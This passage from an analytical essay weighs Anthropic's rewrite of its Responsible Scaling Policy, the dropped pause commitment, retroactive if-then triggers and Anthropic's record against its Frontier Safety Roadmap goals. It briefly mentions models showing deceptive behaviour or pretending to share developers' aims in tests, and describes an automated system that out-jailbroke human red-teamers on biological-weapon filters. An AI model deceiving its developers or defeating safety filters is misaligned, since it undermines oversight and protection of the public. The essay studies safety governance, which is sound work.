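- It could keep the promise and then use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
- It could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company.

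They kept several of their objections. A company that had promised to pause and then released an unsafe model would have faced a scandal, but one that publishes a report calling the risk unacceptable and justifying going ahead probably will not. Other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Anthropic could also have made some promises that were easy to keep and did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve the most capable models.

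Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warned that without thresholds that can halt development, danger may rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm.

### Learning or retreat

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy can look like the behaviour of a proactive organisation. Nobody had been hurt, and Anthropic had not yet reached the triggers that worried it. Karnofsky started pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. He names particular faults, admits his own part in them and expects to find more. Hudson says people at the calculative stage cannot accept that a solution may fail the first time, whereas Karnofsky says the first version of most things is pretty bad. Anthropic also kept the part of the policy that had worked best.

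The timing can equally support the opposite reading. When Anthropic removed the one requirement that could have stopped it, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of having to meet that requirement within two years. Less than nine months later, in November 2026, the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The nearest equivalent in version 2.2 was a trigger that, on Karnofsky's reading, required security the company had no prospect of having. Had version 2.2 still applied, Anthropic would probably have had to pause or use its escape clause, although it could have argued that the old trigger applied only to models that already existed.

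Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees, in person and in writing, that nobody could secure a model's weights against states on that timetable. They told him he lacked the expertise and should defer to the company's head of security. His account is one-sided, but Karnofsky now agrees with him on the substance. Karnofsky had doubted from the start that such security was possible if AI progressed very quickly. He supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to push back on anything they could not do, and hoped that people would "figure something out". An organisation at Hudson's higher stages looks for unwelcome information, whereas Anthropic took years to accept information it had received, apparently more than once, without having to look for it.

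One could try to separate the two readings by asking whether Anthropic also corrects badly designed rules that are easy to keep. It has done so, lengthening its testing interval in 2024 and repeatedly redrafting the trigger for AI research. But a company that revised its rules only because it was learning would sometimes find that a very burdensome requirement was too weak, and Anthropic has not yet tightened any requirement that would burden it as much as a pause.

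Karnofsky's most important lesson is about companies rather than drafting. He does not believe that any frontier developer will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and he thinks it is better to admit that. If he is right, the rewrite was both learning and retreat, because Anthropic learned that it would not do what it had said. This is a problem for the case for deciding in advance, which depends on the early decision still holding when its condition is met. Anthropic kept its decision to build filters, but it dropped its decision to pause before the condition for pausing was met.

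Habryka argues more broadly that for three years, much of the talent in AI safety went into conditional promises and the tests meant to trigger them, when it could have gone into persuading governments to slow AI development directly. "If-then commitments are dead," he writes. That is too sweeping, given what Anthropic built for ASL-3 and how many of the new laws require some form of safety framework. But Karnofsky largely concedes the point about pauses. He does not think any government has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions, and he now expects lawmakers to demand mostly what companies already do.

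### Triggers that someone might have written in 2020

A company can also avoid a costly response by never committing to a trigger while it still seems alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a 2025 post, considers what triggers a careful person would have written in 2020. These might include an AI system showing apparently deceptive behaviour or pretending to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every trigger on such a list. It concludes that developers should act as though they had made the commitment, pausing until safety researchers agree on what protections are needed and the companies have put them in place.

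The author anticipates the objection that some of these cases are ambiguous, and answers that a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting to be sure that it is. The ASL-3 decision followed much the same principle but required a far smaller sacrifice.

A stronger reply is that people in 2020 might have written bad triggers. They had never seen a language model behave deceptively in a test, and might have assumed that a model that did would be close to taking control. People have since used such models for years without a catastrophe. On this view, companies didn't pause when the triggers were met because the triggers turned out not to indicate the danger.

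Something like this happened to Anthropic's early trigger for models that could copy themselves. When Anthropic downgraded the trigger in October 2024, it explained that it had chosen this ability as a placeholder while it worked out what to worry about, and that the ability did not call for ASL-3 at the level it had set. Anthropic may well have been right. But a developer can say the same about every trigger as its models approach it, because a capability nearly always looks less frightening once people have lived with weaker forms of it.

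A fair test would be what the company has learned about the danger, beyond the fact that the capability is arriving. New experiments on what such a model can do would count, but growing used to the capability or discovering that rivals also have it would not. The post's method has a weakness, since anyone who writes a trigger today as if it were 2020 already knows which triggers the models have passed. A company could still usefully apply the method to its own old documents, because nobody can adjust their wording to suit the argument.

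### The roadmap's record

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with public goals, and by autumn 2026 there was enough of a record to compare those goals with the results. It logs and dates every change to its Frontier Safety Roadmap and preserves the original wording in *Previous goals*, so readers can see what it altered. The table covers the goals it had completed, changed or retired by 19 October.

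| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Study what work would be like under extreme security | 15 May, moved to 30 September 2026 | Mostly done, with little work on physical security |
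| Build a prototype that ties a model's output to one set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers can | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal produced the most impressive result. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own filters for biological weapons and compared it with people competing for rewards. In 24 contests (eight questions on each of three generations of filters), the system won 23 and drew one. It took a day or two, whereas the human competition had run for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the contests itself, but it had published the test in February and then passed it early.

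The goal that the company retired is harder to assess. It had planned to examine a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave. It did so at first, found nothing that its existing reviews were missing, and stopped doing it routinely. Stopping was a sensible use of staff time if the check worked. People with Hudson's chronic unease would have wondered whether it worked, and might have planted a few conflicts in the data to see if the check found them. Anthropic also admits that it tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

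When Anthropic postponed the security study in May, ten days before the deadline, it said that the same people could do more good by speeding up a broad programme of security improvements. Karnofsky feared that the old policy had crowded out this work, so the delay is some evidence that the new arrangement lets the company do its most important work first. However, a company that was simply late would give the same explanation. Under the policy, Anthropic is meant to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot meet it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so or has changed its priorities.

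After finishing the report on customers' data, the company decided not to set a dated goal for the work that followed, reasoning that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. That may be true, but the argument is odd because the company publishes its goals in the belief that publicity gets things done.

Overall the record is respectable, and Anthropic has been frank about it. The company also published its second Risk Report in August, about ten days before the six-month deadline. But most of these goals were to produce a prototype, a report or a new internal method, and none required Anthropic to give up a product or a customer. The record supports Karnofsky's claim that achievable public goals get work done, but it provides little evidence of what happens when a goal conflicts with the business.

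In the Roadmap, Anthropic said its systems could plausibly accelerate research dramatically as soon as early 2027, by which time it expected to have met most of its goals. One of these goals, the "eyes on everything" records of its AI development, presents a harder case because the records are due on 1 January 2027, seven weeks after the determination that the threshold had been met. A strict if-then commitment would have required Anthropic to hold back until the records were ready, but the present one requires it to keep working towards them.

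Soon afterwards, on 30 November, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its newest model. The RSP no longer contains a general promise to delay, so this was apparently voluntary. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Six weeks is a noticeable time to withhold a finished product while rivals release theirs, but a late release need not interrupt the training of the next model. The pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require could have lasted years.
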